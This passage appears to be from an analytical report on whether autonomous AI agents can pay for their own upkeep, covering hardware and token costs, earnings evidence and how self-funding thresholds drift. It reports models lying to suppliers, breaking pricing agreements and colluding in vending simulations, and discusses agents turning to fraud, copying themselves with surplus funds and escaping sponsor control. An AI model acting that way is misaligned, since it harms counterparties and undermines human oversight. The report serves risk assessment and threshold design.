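At DeepInfra's prices, a month of the example agent's work would cost $74 on Glimmer, including failed attempts. The same tokens would cost $49 on GPT-5.6 Luna and $22 on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, so a small model isn't always cheaper to buy by the token. Cache reads account for $46 of the $74, and DeepSeek charges less than a tenth as much for them.

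The cost of running the agent on a graphics card depends on how many hours the work takes. Meta measured Glimmer on an RTX 5090 at 74.9 tokens per second, or 233.4 with a small helper model that drafts several tokens at a time for the main model to check. Long histories slow a model down, so the lower speed is the safer assumption. At that speed, the agent's 12 million output tokens, including those from failed attempts, take 44.5 hours. Processing the 48 million tokens of new input adds about 9 hours, assuming a rate of 1,500 per second. Cache reads add no time as long as the history stays in the card's memory. The card would be busy for about 53 hours, or 7% of the month.

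This doesn't account for Glimmer's context limit. The agent's calls average 100,000 tokens and Glimmer accepts at most about 131,000, so the agent would have to shorten its history on long jobs.

Local AI Master gives the RTX 5090's list price as $1,999, but buyers may have to pay more. The AI Bench prices a used RTX 4090, the previous model, at $1,800 and estimates that this is 50–60% of the cost of a 5090, which implies $3,000 to $3,600. The example uses $3,000 for the card and assumes $1,000 for the rest of the computer. Over three years, with no resale value, that is $111 a month. Local AI Master's electricity estimate implies about 720 watts in use, at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Assuming 100 watts when idle, electricity costs $16 a month.

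Rental rates for gaming cards vary, so the table uses 50 cents an hour as a placeholder. It shows the monthly inference cost for the example agent and for heavier workloads with the same mix of tokens.

| Share of the month the card is busy | 7% (example agent) | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens from DeepInfra | $74 | $251 | $502 | $1,003 |
| Tokens from Doubleword | $21 | $69 | $138 | $277 |
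| Rented card, busy hours only | $27 | $90 | $180 | $360 |
| Rented card, whole month | $360 | $360 | $360 | $360 |
| Bought computer | $127 | $139 | $155 | $189 |
| Computer already paid for | $16 | $28 | $44 | $78 |

Buying a computer becomes cheaper than buying tokens from DeepInfra once the card is busy 13% of the month, or about 94 hours. The example agent would need 1.8 times as much work to reach that point. If the computer also ran the scaffolding and replaced the $30 server, 10% of the month would be enough. To beat Doubleword's prices, the card would have to be busy 58% of the time.

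If an agent rents the card only for the hours it is busy, renting is cheaper than DeepInfra at any rate below $1.39 an hour. At 50 cents an hour, renting is also cheaper than buying until the card is busy 42% of the time. But an agent can rent this way only if it can save up its jobs and run them together. An agent that has to respond at any moment must rent the card all month. At 50 cents an hour, that costs more than DeepInfra until the card is busy 36% of the time, and more than buying at every level of use.

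Renting a data-centre chip costs far too much for one agent. Silicon Data's November figure for an H100 was $3.10 an hour, or $2,232 a month, which is as much as 30 such agents would pay DeepInfra. Renting could be cheaper if more than 30 agents shared the chip. Sharing works because much of the cost of producing a token comes from reading the model's parameters from memory, and one reading can serve many requests (PitchBook, 2026). NVIDIA reports more than 20,000 tokens per second for Glimmer on a single Blackwell Ultra chip, compared with 75 for one person using an RTX 5090 without the helper model. At 75 tokens per second, the electricity alone costs about 40 cents per million output tokens, more than the 32 cents Doubleword charges.

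If someone has already paid for the home computer, running the example agent on it would cost $16 a month, which is still less than at any of the four hosting companies.

Failed attempts also add much less to the cost on an owned card, because each one uses only time and electricity. If three out of four attempts failed, the agent's bill at DeepInfra would rise from $74 to $248, while the cost of the bought computer would rise from $127 to $138. An unreliable model is therefore more practical on an owned card, if the agent can tell which attempts succeeded.

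### Whether cheap models converge on the best ones

If small models keep closing the gap, more and more paid work will become possible on cheap hardware. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the gap will close. A "meek" model is one that somebody trains or runs on a limited budget. Their argument starts from an observed relationship between training and performance,

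```
loss = A·C^(−α) + L0
```

where C is the amount of computation used in training, and loss measures how badly the model predicts text. L0 is the loss that would remain however much computation the developer used, and A and α are constants. With their value of 0.155 for α, ten times as much computation removes only about 30% of the loss above L0.

Suppose one developer always spends $1,000 a year on training, while another increases its spending 3.6-fold every year. Better chips and algorithms make each dollar go about 3.9 times as far each year for both of them. With these numbers, the second developer's lead grows for a little over three years, then shrinks because both are approaching the same limit. An older estimate of α moves the peak to about ten years.

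The gap closes faster for someone who only wants to run models. Gundlach and colleagues use Epoch AI's slowest estimate of falling inference prices, 9-fold a year, and assume that a fixed budget can therefore run a model nine times larger each year. In their model, a tenfold increase in size requires a hundredfold increase in training computation, because a larger model also needs more data. Once better algorithms are included, the effective training computation of the model this user can afford to run grows about 227-fold a year, compared with 14-fold for the best models, so the user can before long afford to run the best model available.

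Gundlach and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether cheap or small models are catching up with the best ones. On MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, models costing 50 cents to $1 per million tokens quickly closed in on the best models overall. But the comparison between models of a fixed size and the best models was inconclusive, and the gap may have been growing.

Long jobs are a serious problem for the convergence argument. Suppose the best model gets 99% of steps right and a cheap one gets 97%. The difference hardly matters for a single step, but in a 50-step job that one mistake would ruin, the best model succeeds 61% of the time and the cheap one 22%. Real agents can fix some of their mistakes, so the gap is probably smaller in practice. If both models later improve to 99.9% and 99.7%, they finish 95% and 86% of these jobs, and the gap is then widest on longer ones. Gundlach and colleagues'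 own calculations show the same pattern, with the best models keeping their lead longer when a task has more steps.

Glimmer's scores are consistent with this. It gets 94.7% on a set of competition maths problems but only 23.5% on a test of banking customer service, where an agent has to complete a long exchange and use tools correctly. Artificial Analysis ranks the banking score among the best for models of Glimmer's size.

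Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that their analysis assumes a fixed goal, predicting human text. Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. This could give the best models skills that a small model wouldn't gain from reading more text. Competition is another exception, since a slightly better model may win most of the time. A cheap model could be useless to an agent that earns money by trading against other agents, even if the model scores almost as well on every test.

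The argument also depends on hardware getting cheaper, which Gundlach and colleagues assume happens 1.4-fold a year. Gaming cards may not be following that trend. The AI Bench's price for a used RTX 4090 is higher than the card's list price, which was $1,599. The wider chip shortage could be one reason, and in November Epoch AI still described demand for AI chips as exceeding supply. If the RTX 5090's price doubled to $6,000, the example computer would have to be busy 22% of the time instead of 13% to beat DeepInfra's current prices. Hosting companies' costs would rise too, so the actual increase would probably be smaller.

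### Estimating upkeep without a bill

An agent that runs on its own hardware is much harder to assess because no provider counts its tokens or sends a bill. The example computer uses about 105 kilowatt-hours a month, which would be part of a household's or an office's electricity bill. There may be a receipt for the graphics card, but it doesn't show whether the card is used for an agent or for gaming.

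An assessor who knows the model and roughly how many hours it is busy can still make an estimate from the hardware, as in the example above. The price a hosting company charges for the same tokens is a useful check. An agent that could switch to DeepInfra would need no more than about $129 a month, including its server, searches and payment fees, whatever its own hardware costs.

It is less clear whether the purchase price of the computer should count. If the computer also runs the scaffolding, the example agent's upkeep is $152 a month with the purchase price spread over three years, and $41 without it. An agent earning $60 a month would therefore be self-funding only if the purchase price is left out. The $41 figure is the right one for deciding whether the agent can keep running for now, because it already has the card, although whoever has the computer can still unplug it. Over several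 years, the $152 figure is more realistic, because the agent will eventually need a new card.

A rule that counted only invoices from AI providers would treat the agent's inference as free. The break-even revenue would then be $25 a month, which covers searches and payment fees but not the $16 of electricity the agent also needs. A rule for such agents has to allow estimates and specify how to treat hardware that someone has already bought.

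### The smallest model that can do the job

The smallest model that customers will accept determines what hardware an agent needs and whether it needs a provider at all. When a developer releases a small model that can do a certain kind of work, the break-even revenue for that work can fall even if no company changes its prices. The example agent needs to earn $1,471 a month to break even on GPT-6.2 Astra. If a model like Glimmer became good enough for the same customers, the agent would need about $129 through DeepInfra, or $41 on a computer that someone had already paid for.

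Going by the measured lags, work that only today's best model can do might be possible with an open-weight model in roughly four to seven months, and on a gaming card in roughly six months to a year. Long jobs will probably take longer, for the reasons above. The estimate for gaming cards rests mostly on data from 2025.

An assessor could find out whether a particular agent has already reached this point by running a sample of its jobs on several models that fit on a 24 or 32 GB card. Testing Glimmer alone wouldn't be fair, because another model of about the same size might succeed where it fails. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* gives Glimmer a score of 6 on an index where the median for comparable models is 12.

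## What agents earn, and whether income falls along with costs

If an agent needs only $41 a month to run on a computer someone already owns, even a small income would cover its costs. But much less is known about what agents earn than about what they cost. Qu and colleagues point to a lack of benchmarks that measure revenue and running costs together, so an agent can do well on a test without anyone knowing whether its work would have covered its running costs.

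The results so far come from simulations, tests on real freelance jobs, and trials with real money. Agents make money fairly reliably in simulations, but most that have looked for real customers have earned very little.

### Simulated businesses

Vending-Bench, a test by the AI safety company Andon Labs, puts an agent in charge of a simulated vending machine. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which the agent runs the business for a simulated year. It orders stock, sets prices, pays daily fees and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it.

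In a simulated competition that Andon Labs reported in July 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival vending machines on the same busy street. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). If all of that were profit, it would be about $930 a month. That income would cover the example agent's upkeep nearly nine times over on GPT-5.6 Luna, but would not cover it on GPT-6.2 Astra.

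*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a newer simulation, also reports what the models cost to run. Each agent had 20 vending machines, a shared warehouse and 40,000 yuan in cash for 180 simulated days. Five models had three attempts each, and all 15 ended with more than the starting money. The last column below is a rough estimate of the inference bill, calculated from the other two columns.

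| Agent | Final net assets (yuan) | Gain per dollar of inference (yuan) | Implied inference bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309,350 | 1,117 | $241 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148,430 | 7,023 | $15 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 133,920 | 31,010 | $3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103,040 | 3,235 | $19 |
| Kimi K3 | 91,520 | 1,920 | $27 |
| Fixed rules, no language model | 210,970 | – | – |

GPT-6.1 Sol had the lowest gain per dollar of inference, but it was still roughly $160 (at about 7 yuan to the dollar). Free inference would have increased its profit by less than 1%.

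These profits depend partly on what Shi and colleagues assumed about profit margins and how strongly customers react to prices. But they based customer demand on six months of sales from 99 real machines, and the simulator reproduced total sales in a later test period to within 0.7%. The agents also started with machines already in place and customers walking past, so the test measures how well they manage a business that already has buyers.

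The last row of the table shows that a fairly simple stock-control program, with no inference bill, made more money than four of the five models. An owner who had that program would have little reason to pay for one of those four.

### Real freelance jobs

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on projects that freelancers completed for pay on Upwork, such as architectural plans, animated adverts and data analysis. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version. The projects' median price was $200 and the average was $633, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*.

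When the index launched, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects. Less than a year later, in July 2026, the rates were 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

The spending limits allow an estimate of whether this work would pay. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project. If it always spent the full amount and clients paid only for acceptable work, each accepted project would cost $949 in inference, well above the average price. But most projects finished below the limit, and the price of Anthropic's leading model has fallen since. The example agent's mix of tokens costs about half as much on Fable 5.2 as it did on Fable 5, so the $150 would become about $76, and each accepted project would cost at most about $482. An agent that attempted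 every project would then have at least about $150 left per accepted project to pay for platform fees and computer time.

This assumes that the accepted projects were worth as much as the average project. That may be roughly right, because the Center for AI Safety found that success rates didn't fall for projects that took people longer.

Getting work is a bigger problem for a real agent. Each project in the index comes with a complete brief, and Scale Labs left out jobs that require direct contact with clients. On a real platform, an agent whose work 84% of clients rejected would soon have terrible reviews and probably lose its account. To avoid this, it would have to turn down jobs it couldn't do or withhold bad work.

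Current agents seem poor at recognising bad work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge from a leading model, and it approved 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted only 6.25%. If GPT-5.5 delivered only the work this judge approved, clients would still reject at least 65% of it.

### Trading

An agent that trades doesn't have to persuade anyone to hire it, but it does need capital. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of the field, estimates the yearly inference bill by multiplying the number of trading days, the number of decisions per day and the cost of each decision. *The Price of Thought* (2026) compares that bill with the agent's capital, in basis points (hundredths of a percent):

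```
inference cost (bps) = 10,000 × C / A
```

Suppose a trading agent makes ten decisions a day, each using 5 cents of inference, over 252 trading days. It spends $126 a year on inference, which is 12.6% of its capital if it has $1,000 but only 0.126% if it has $100,000. Cheaper inference could therefore determine whether a small trader survives, but would hardly matter to a large one.

Both also pay for each trade. *The Price of Thought* assumes a cost of 10 basis points for each purchase or sale, so an agent that replaced its whole portfolio every trading day would pay about 50% of its capital a year in trading costs, even if inference were free.

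In *Can Agentic Trading Systems Pay for Their Own Intelligence?*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) present TradeLens, a toolkit that uses an agent's trading records and logs to work out how much profit came from the model's decisions and what those decisions cost. They found that an agent's viability depended on whether its decisions made money. DeepSeek-V3.2 picked poor assets, and GLM-4.7 lost money through bad timing. More capital, more frequent trading or a different system design only strengthened or weakened whatever value the decisions already had.

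The largest live record gives a similar result. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) studied two groups of agents on systems that their own research group designed. The first had 3,505 accounts that traded real cryptocurrency for 21 days in February and March. The second had 500 to 599 agents and traded from June to August. Neither group showed any ability to predict whether prices would rise or fall.

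The agents were also bad at keeping gains. About 43% of positions were up by at least 3% at some point in their first 24 hours, but nearly half of those ended in a loss. A fixed rule for closing positions, which has no inference costs, would have added 0.39% per position. A simple rule also improved on the model's judgment in AutoVend.

### Shops with real customers

The best-known success is a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, which a version of Claude ran with help from Andon Labs. It lost money in its first phase. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that loss-making weeks had largely disappeared by December 2025, after the company switched to newer models and added tools for checking costs, researching suppliers and tracking customers. One of the most useful changes was making the agent check prices and delivery times before quoting them.

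This is evidence that an agent can sell goods for more than they cost. It doesn't show much about whether an agent can pay for itself, because people delivered the goods, stocked the shelves and rescued the agent from bad deals, and Anthropic's account includes no figure for their time or for inference. The customers were the company's own staff, who already knew about the shop and were curious about it. When the *Wall Street Journal* tried the system in its newsroom, reporters talked the agent into giving away its entire stock.

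Andon Labs has since moved on to shops and cafés (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, 2026). In April 2026 it opened a shop in San Francisco, giving the agent in charge $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit (KTVU, *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*). The agent hired staff but also placed large unnecessary orders, and at one point the shop's total revenue was $2,000. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) and Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* both report that the shop was still losing money in September. The Slashdot piece passes on a local reporter's account of a shop without customers.

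An AI-run café in Stockholm has the same problem. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reported in November that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many of those days its tokens cost at least as much as it took in. Even with free inference, nine sales at, say, $8 each would leave only $72 for that day's ingredients, rent and wages, which is far too little for almost any café.

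### Agents looking for work online

One agent that sold digital work earned far less than its server cost, although having no rent or shelves to pay for should make break-even easier to reach. In August 2026 a developer in Poland gave the agent a server, the task of paying for itself, and a cryptocurrency wallet holding 21.50 USDC, a digital currency worth about a dollar per unit. The agent earned 1.11 USDC in a month, while the server cost an estimated $10 a day.

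The developer put costs at roughly 125 times the agent's income. But 30 days of server costs at $10 a day comes to $300, or 270 times the income. A factor of 125 would match about two weeks of server costs. The wallet balance is public, but the server cost is an estimate, and the developer gave no separate figure for inference.

The other detailed account is *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, a blog post by the agent samiopenlife about its own finances. The agent had $30 a day to spend on inference. Its only income was $50 for building a bot in its second week.

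Qu and colleagues also mention more successful agents. One published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or roughly 10 cents a post. The example agent needs about $24 a week on Luna, so that income would cover its costs about eight times over while it lasted. Another, Truth Terminal, is a chatbot with a social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet. They cite a 2025 BBC report that called it a crypto millionaire. They caution that most agents with their own wallets rely on a single source of income, which a change in one platform's rules could end. That source is usually issuing a "meme coin", a cryptocurrency whose value depends mainly on online attention.

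The table shows how free inference would have affected the finances of the three agents with published incomes. Where an account gives no server cost, the table uses an assumed figure of $30 a month.

| Agent | Period | Income | Inference | Server | With free inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent in Poland | 30 days | $1.11 | Not reported | $300 | $298.89 short |
| samiopenlife | 79 days | $50 | $2,370 | $79 (assumed) | $29 short |
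| Blog-post agent | 7 days | About $200 | Not reported | $7 (assumed) | $193 ahead |

Cheaper inference would not have helped the agent in Poland unless its server bill also fell. Even on a $30 server, it would have earned less than 4% of what it needed. For samiopenlife, inference was nearly the whole expense, and its price would have had to fall 47-fold to match the $50. At 13-fold a year, that would take about 18 months and still leave nothing for a server. Samiopenlife also earned nothing after its second week, so by then any running cost would have exceeded its income.

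Single cases like these prove very little. Even if half of all such agents could support themselves, two picked at random would both fail a quarter of the time. These two aren't a random sample. The developer in Poland was applying for a grant to continue the experiment, and samiopenlife was asking readers for money in the post. The $200 figure comes from a LinkedIn post by the agent's builder and covers one week.

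People also choose which results to publish, and it's hard to know which way that biases the evidence. Someone with a profitable agent may keep quiet to avoid attracting competitors, or may advertise it to sell something. Most people whose agents fail probably switch them off and publish nothing. The developer in Poland pointed out that one agent's failure can't show whether agents in general are unable to pay for themselves or whether that agent wasn't good enough.

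### Too few buyers and too little trust

Poor work doesn't seem to have been the main problem for the agent in Poland. It entered 50 contests that pay for completed tasks, and nobody rejected any of its entries. Two took first place, one against 128 people. All of its income came from those contests, at an average of about two cents per entry. The 12 tools it offered on a software marketplace attracted no users.

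The developer then measured sales in a market meant for agents. The market uses x402, a payment system that lets software pay other software for online services. On 21 August its registry contained 15,155 listings, which together had taken in about $32,000 over the previous 30 days. One gift-card service took in 68% of that, and the median listing earned two cents a month. Another marketplace had 290 agents offering services but had never recorded a contract.

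Excluding the gift-card service, the registry took in about $10,200 a month, enough to support about 130 copies of the example agent on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. If inference were free, each copy would still need $55 a month, and the same revenue would support about 185. Both numbers are far below the 15,000 listings, even though one operator can own many of them. The revenue figure covers one registry in one month, and customers can pay agents in other ways, but it suggests that agents were paying each other very little.

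Samiopenlife's agent had more trouble with access. It wrote articles for the programming site dev.to for about 30 days until the site banned its account. Zenn, a Japanese site, also suspended it. According to the agent, neither site gave a reason. A third site limited how often it could post. On one marketplace for agents, customers turned down all its bids, and on another no jobs appeared. All five possible sources of income failed within 40 days.

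An agent that is banned from a platform loses more than the income from one account. A new account has no reviews, and the platform may require an identity check that the agent can't pass. Customers also have reasons to be wary of an agent, because they may have nobody to complain to if the work is bad, and checking it themselves takes time. Cheaper tokens don't remove these obstacles, but they let an agent look for customers for longer on the same money.

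### The argument that competition lowers income with cost

Even if agents find customers, cheaper inference might not increase their profits. Anyone can buy access to the same models, so many agents can do the same work, and starting another one costs little. If the price of a job is well above the cost of doing it, new agents should enter the market and undercut the existing ones until little profit is left. So when inference gets cheaper, the price of the job should fall too.

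The example agent completes 120 jobs a month. OpenAI's July price cut lowered its upkeep on Luna from $2.51 to 87 cents a job. If the agent charged $3 a job, the cut would have raised its monthly surplus from $59 to about $256. But rivals with the same costs could then undercut it until the price settled at around 87 cents. Its monthly income would then have dropped from $360 to about $104, just enough to cover its upkeep.

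So even if the argument is right, agents could still support themselves. Agents that can't cover their costs run out of money and leave the market, and the ones that stay roughly break even. Losing their surplus would still matter for safety, because in Qu and colleagues' scheme an agent uses its surplus to pay for copies of itself.

An agent with a sponsor could push the price below the break-even point, because it can sell at a loss for as long as the sponsor is willing to pay. Customers can also use the model themselves. On Luna, the inference for one of these jobs costs about 41 cents including failed attempts, so a customer who already has a coding assistant may see no reason to pay an agent 87 cents. An independent agent would have to offer something extra, such as saving the customer time.

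The evidence supports the premises only in part. Many agents can plausibly do the same routine work. Qu and colleagues expect agents to push down wages for standardised digital tasks, particularly junior software work, where tests can show whether the result is good. But the best model in the Remote Labor Index failed on 84% of projects, so for most of that work there aren't yet many capable agents to compete. An agent that can do work most others can't tends not to keep that advantage for long, because competitors can buy the same model as soon as its developer sells access. If the developer keeps the model to itself, open-weight models may match it some months later.

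Entry is also easier in some markets than in others. Listing a service on the x402 registry is far easier for an agent than building up a trusted account on a platform with many human customers. The registry had thousands of sellers, and hundreds of listings appeared and disappeared every day. The total fell by almost 5% in ten days, which is consistent with sellers giving up on a market with too few buyers.

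Vending-Bench gives a small example of price competition. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, according to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026). Attempts to keep prices high failed, but Opus 5 still made a record profit. Undercutting hadn't removed the profit from the market, which isn't surprising with only three sellers. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) is a mathematical model of agents that bid for each other's unfinished work. It also charges every agent for its own inference and drops the assumption of perfect competition made in earlier work.

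No agent in the live trials sold enough work to show whether agents' prices follow their costs. An assessor could test this for an agent by comparing what customers paid per accepted job in the months before and after a large drop in its running costs.

### Income that doesn't follow running costs

Reputation is the most obvious reason an agent's income might not fall along with its costs. Anyone can copy an agent's software, but a new copy doesn't have the original's reviews or regular customers. If customers can't easily judge the work before they pay, they may prefer an agent with 500 good reviews to a cheaper one with none. The agent with the reviews could still charge much of its old price when inference gets cheaper, so its surplus would grow. Reputation matters less when customers can test the result, as with code that has to pass a set of tests. An agent also loses its reputation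 if the platform closes its account.

An agent with capital can earn income without customers. At a safe return of 4% a year, it would need about $31,000 to pay for its upkeep on Luna indefinitely, down from about $90,000 before the July cut. Cheaper inference lowers the agent's costs without lowering the interest it earns. This applies only to an agent that has already received or saved a large sum, and a drafter would have to decide whether investment income counts as the agent's own revenue. Profits from active trading are less secure, because other traders can copy a successful strategy until it stops working.

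An agent could also find a niche. Qu and colleagues answer the objection that self-funding is too difficult by noting that an agent doesn't need to be profitable at everything or all the time. A niche worth $150 a month couldn't have supported the example agent on Luna before July, but it can now. It can't support two such agents, since each would get $75 and need $104. A rival could try to take over the whole niche, but the income might be too small to attract one. This protection from competition weakens as costs fall. If upkeep dropped to $60, the niche could support two agents, and the first would lose half its income if a second arrived.

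Fraud is the most worrying exception. A fraud victim doesn't compare offers from several sellers, so nothing pushes the amount stolen down towards the cost of running the agent. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent trying to maximise its income might find illegal work far more profitable than honest work. Language models already help people produce spam and phishing messages, and the model with the record score in Vending-Bench lied to its suppliers.

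Cheaper inference also makes less effective fraud worthwhile. Suppose each successful attempt brings in $200. At one cent per attempt, an agent breaks even if it succeeds once in 20,000 tries. At a tenth of a cent, one success in 200,000 is enough. Competition has some effect, because more scams make people warier and lead companies to improve their filters. This lowers the success rate, but there is no reason why it should fall as fast as token prices. Qu and colleagues give no figures for what agents earn from fraud, so their evidence doesn't show how common this already is. If an assessor assumed that such an agent's income would fall along with its costs, the forecast could be far too low.

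## How the wording of a threshold decides which way it drifts

Whether an agent's income falls along with its costs matters most when a self-funding threshold compares the two. A threshold can also be set as a sum of money, a number of days, a number of copies or an amount of computation, and falling costs affect each kind differently.

An agent that earns $2,000 a month and costs $1,000 to run has a monthly surplus of $1,000, enough to run one more copy of itself. If the running cost falls fivefold, to $200, the same $1,000 would pay for five copies. A rule that applies at a surplus of $1,000 would then take effect only once an agent could afford five copies, rather than one. A break-even rule would instead cover more agents, including some that are much worse at earning money, because it would apply at an income of $200 rather than $1,000.

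Falling costs can make the same rule stricter in one sense and laxer in another. It gets stricter if it applies to agents with lower incomes than before, and laxer if an agent can afford more copies of itself before the rule applies.

### One or two years of falling costs

The table applies four yearly rates of decline to upkeep of $1,000 a month. The 7% rate is Zhu's figure for the posted prices of existing models, and the 40% rate is Zhu's figure after adjusting for capability. The fivefold rate is the low end of what Gundlach and colleagues found for a fixed benchmark score, and the 13-fold rate is the average that Roodman and Bye report.

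| Yearly fall | Upkeep after 1 year | Upkeep after 2 years | Copies $1,000 pays for after 1 year | Copies after 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | $930 | $865 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 40% | $600 | $360 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 5-fold | $200 | $40 | 5 | 25 |
| 13-fold | $77 | $6 | 13 | 169 |

These figures assume that every cost falls at the same rate. Suppose instead that, as with the example agent, $55 of the $1,000 pays for a server, searches and fees that don't follow token prices. If the other costs fall 13-fold a year, upkeep after two years is $61 instead of $6, and $1,000 pays for 16 copies instead of 169. At 7% or 40% a year, the fixed costs make little difference.

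The two-year figure at 13-fold also depends on how new the agent's line of work is, because prices fall fastest for new abilities. If the quarterly decline slows steadily from Roodman and Bye's 66% to their 32%, the price falls about 350-fold in the first two years. For a level of ability that is already two years old, a decline of 32% a quarter lowers the price only 22-fold over the next two years. Upkeep of $1,000 would fall to about $3 in the first case and $46 in the second, before any fixed costs.

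### What each wording holds constant

In the next table, upkeep starts at $1,000 and falls fivefold in a year. The last two columns show how many additional copies an agent could pay for at the income that triggers each rule.

| The rule applies when | What stays constant | Income needed now | Income needed a year later | Copies now | Copies a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income reaches $2,000 | Sum earned | $2,000 | $2,000 | 1 | 9 |
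| Surplus reaches $1,000 | Sum left over | $2,000 | $1,200 | 1 | 5 |
| Income covers upkeep | Ratio of income to upkeep | $1,000 | $200 | 0 | 0 |
| Income covers upkeep for 90 days | Ratio and period | $1,000 | $200 | 0 | 0 |
| Surplus pays for one more copy | Number of copies | $2,000 | $400 | 1 | 1 |
| Income buys chip time that costs $2,000 today | Amount of chip time | $2,000 | $1,300 | 1 | 5.5 |

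A threshold set at a fixed income loosens the most as running costs fall. The agent needs as much money as before, but by the time it earns that much it can afford nine copies. A threshold set at a fixed surplus gets stricter because an agent spends less on upkeep and so reaches it on a lower income, but it also gets looser because the agent can afford five copies by then. The tightening has a limit, since no agent can have a $1,000 surplus on less than $1,000 of income, while the loosening continues for as long as copies get cheaper.

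People probably choose fixed sums because they are easy to state. A question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *Will AI successfully act on the instruction* (2024), asks whether an AI will make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months, starting with $100,000. Nobody proposed this test of ability as a regulation. If a regulator adopted the sum as a threshold, an agent that stopped at $900,000 would stay below it but could run 900 agents for a month at $1,000 each. After a 13-fold fall in costs, it could run 11,700.

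Under a break-even rule, the revenue an agent needs falls as its running costs fall. If customers pay $10 for each accepted job, an agent with monthly upkeep of $1,000 needs 100 accepted jobs a month to break even. If upkeep falls to $200, it needs only 20.

Requiring an agent to fund itself for a number of days raises the question of whether savings count. In *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026) built EternalSeedBox, a program that shares freely licensed videos, holds a Bitcoin wallet and rents its own server for €98 a month, or €3.27 a day. Every 12 hours it uses fixed rules to decide whether to extend its lease, pay for a copy of itself on another server, or send its money to another copy because its own lease is about to end. In a simulation, they gave one copy €10,000 and no income. It grew to 33 servers within 25 days, and the last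 copy ran out of money on day 153.

A rule that applied to anything that ran for 90 days without a sponsor would have covered this program, although it earned nothing. The same €10,000 would have kept one server running for more than eight years if the program had made no copies. So if savings count, the rule measures thrift as much as earning power, and it ranks a program that copies itself below one that doesn't. It also gets stricter quickly as costs fall, because a given balance lasts longer. The rule in the table avoids these problems by comparing income received with upkeep over the same period.

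The wording also has to specify which costs count. In a post written in the voice of an agent, AgentForge (2026) describes a rule the agent's owner set in March, which required it to cover its running costs of $300 a month within 90 days or shut down. The post doesn't specify whether the target would change with the bill. If the bill were entirely for inference and fell at a rate of 13-fold a year, it would be about $160 a month by the deadline.

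A longer period also requires more reliability, and cheaper tokens only partly provide it. An agent that covers its costs in 80% of months has about a 26% chance of doing so six months in a row, if the months are independent. If lower costs raise the 80% to 95%, that chance rises to 74%. But an agent can also fail by losing track of a long plan, whatever its tokens cost. *On Economics of A(S)I Agents*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that agents will first complete month-long autonomous plans a quarter of the time in early 2028, and half the time in January 2029. The forecast assumes no qualitative change in how models work, and the dates would come 7 to 16 months earlier if one of its main parameters improved.

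A rule about copies doesn't get laxer, because the number of copies stays constant. It gets stricter at the same rate as a break-even rule. Google's 2024 autonomy level was a rule of this kind, but it didn't specify how many copies the model had to sustain or for how long. Both affect how much money the model needs. One more EternalSeedBox server, for example, costs €3.27 for a day or €98 for a month. But with its default settings, the program makes a copy only if it holds enough for about 160 days of rent, or €523. This covers a month's lease and some savings for the copy, plus 90 days' rent that the program keeps for itself.

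Qu and colleagues suppose that an agent copies itself once its accumulated capital exceeds a "replication budget", so a gift could trigger copying as well as a surplus could. *Autonomous replication and adaptation*, an informal post by a researcher at ARC Evals (now METR), requires a surplus and also requires that each copy have roughly the resources the original agent started with. Cheaper inference doesn't much reduce the cost of a copy that must start with the same sum of money, so this threshold drifts more slowly than one that only requires the copy to run.

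A drafter who words a threshold in terms of computation could mean different things by the word. METR's (2024) example protocol for testing autonomous abilities mentions work on what an AI system would need in order to acquire, pay for and maintain its own graphics chips at scale. A threshold based on that idea would be set as an amount of chip time. Roodman and Bye write that the price of AI falls six times faster than the price of computation. They seem to be comparing logarithmic rates, since they also write that the price of AI falls 54 times faster than that of electricity, which got cheaper too. On that reading, computation gets about 35% cheaper a year, close to the 30% that Gundlach and colleagues used, and the table applies this rate.

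A chip-time rule therefore applies at a lower dollar income each year, but if upkeep falls by more than 35% a year, an agent can afford more copies before reaching that income. If upkeep fell by only 7%, the rule would apply at an income of $1,300, when an agent could afford less than half of another copy after paying its own upkeep of $930. A chip shortage that doubled rents would double the income at which the rule applies, even while better software made each agent cheaper to run. A rule based on the price of a set number of tokens from a model of fixed ability would behave much like a break-even rule, because those tokens make up most of an agent's upkeep.

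All these wordings involve a price. The Asterisk conversation *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* considers a test that doesn't, which is whether AI systems could keep themselves going if every human died. They would have to repair machinery, run power plants and turn quartz into chips. Cheaper tokens would hardly affect that test. But an agent could be beyond any sponsor's control many years before it could open a mine, so the test would be useless as an early warning of financial independence.

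### When a break-even test doesn't drift

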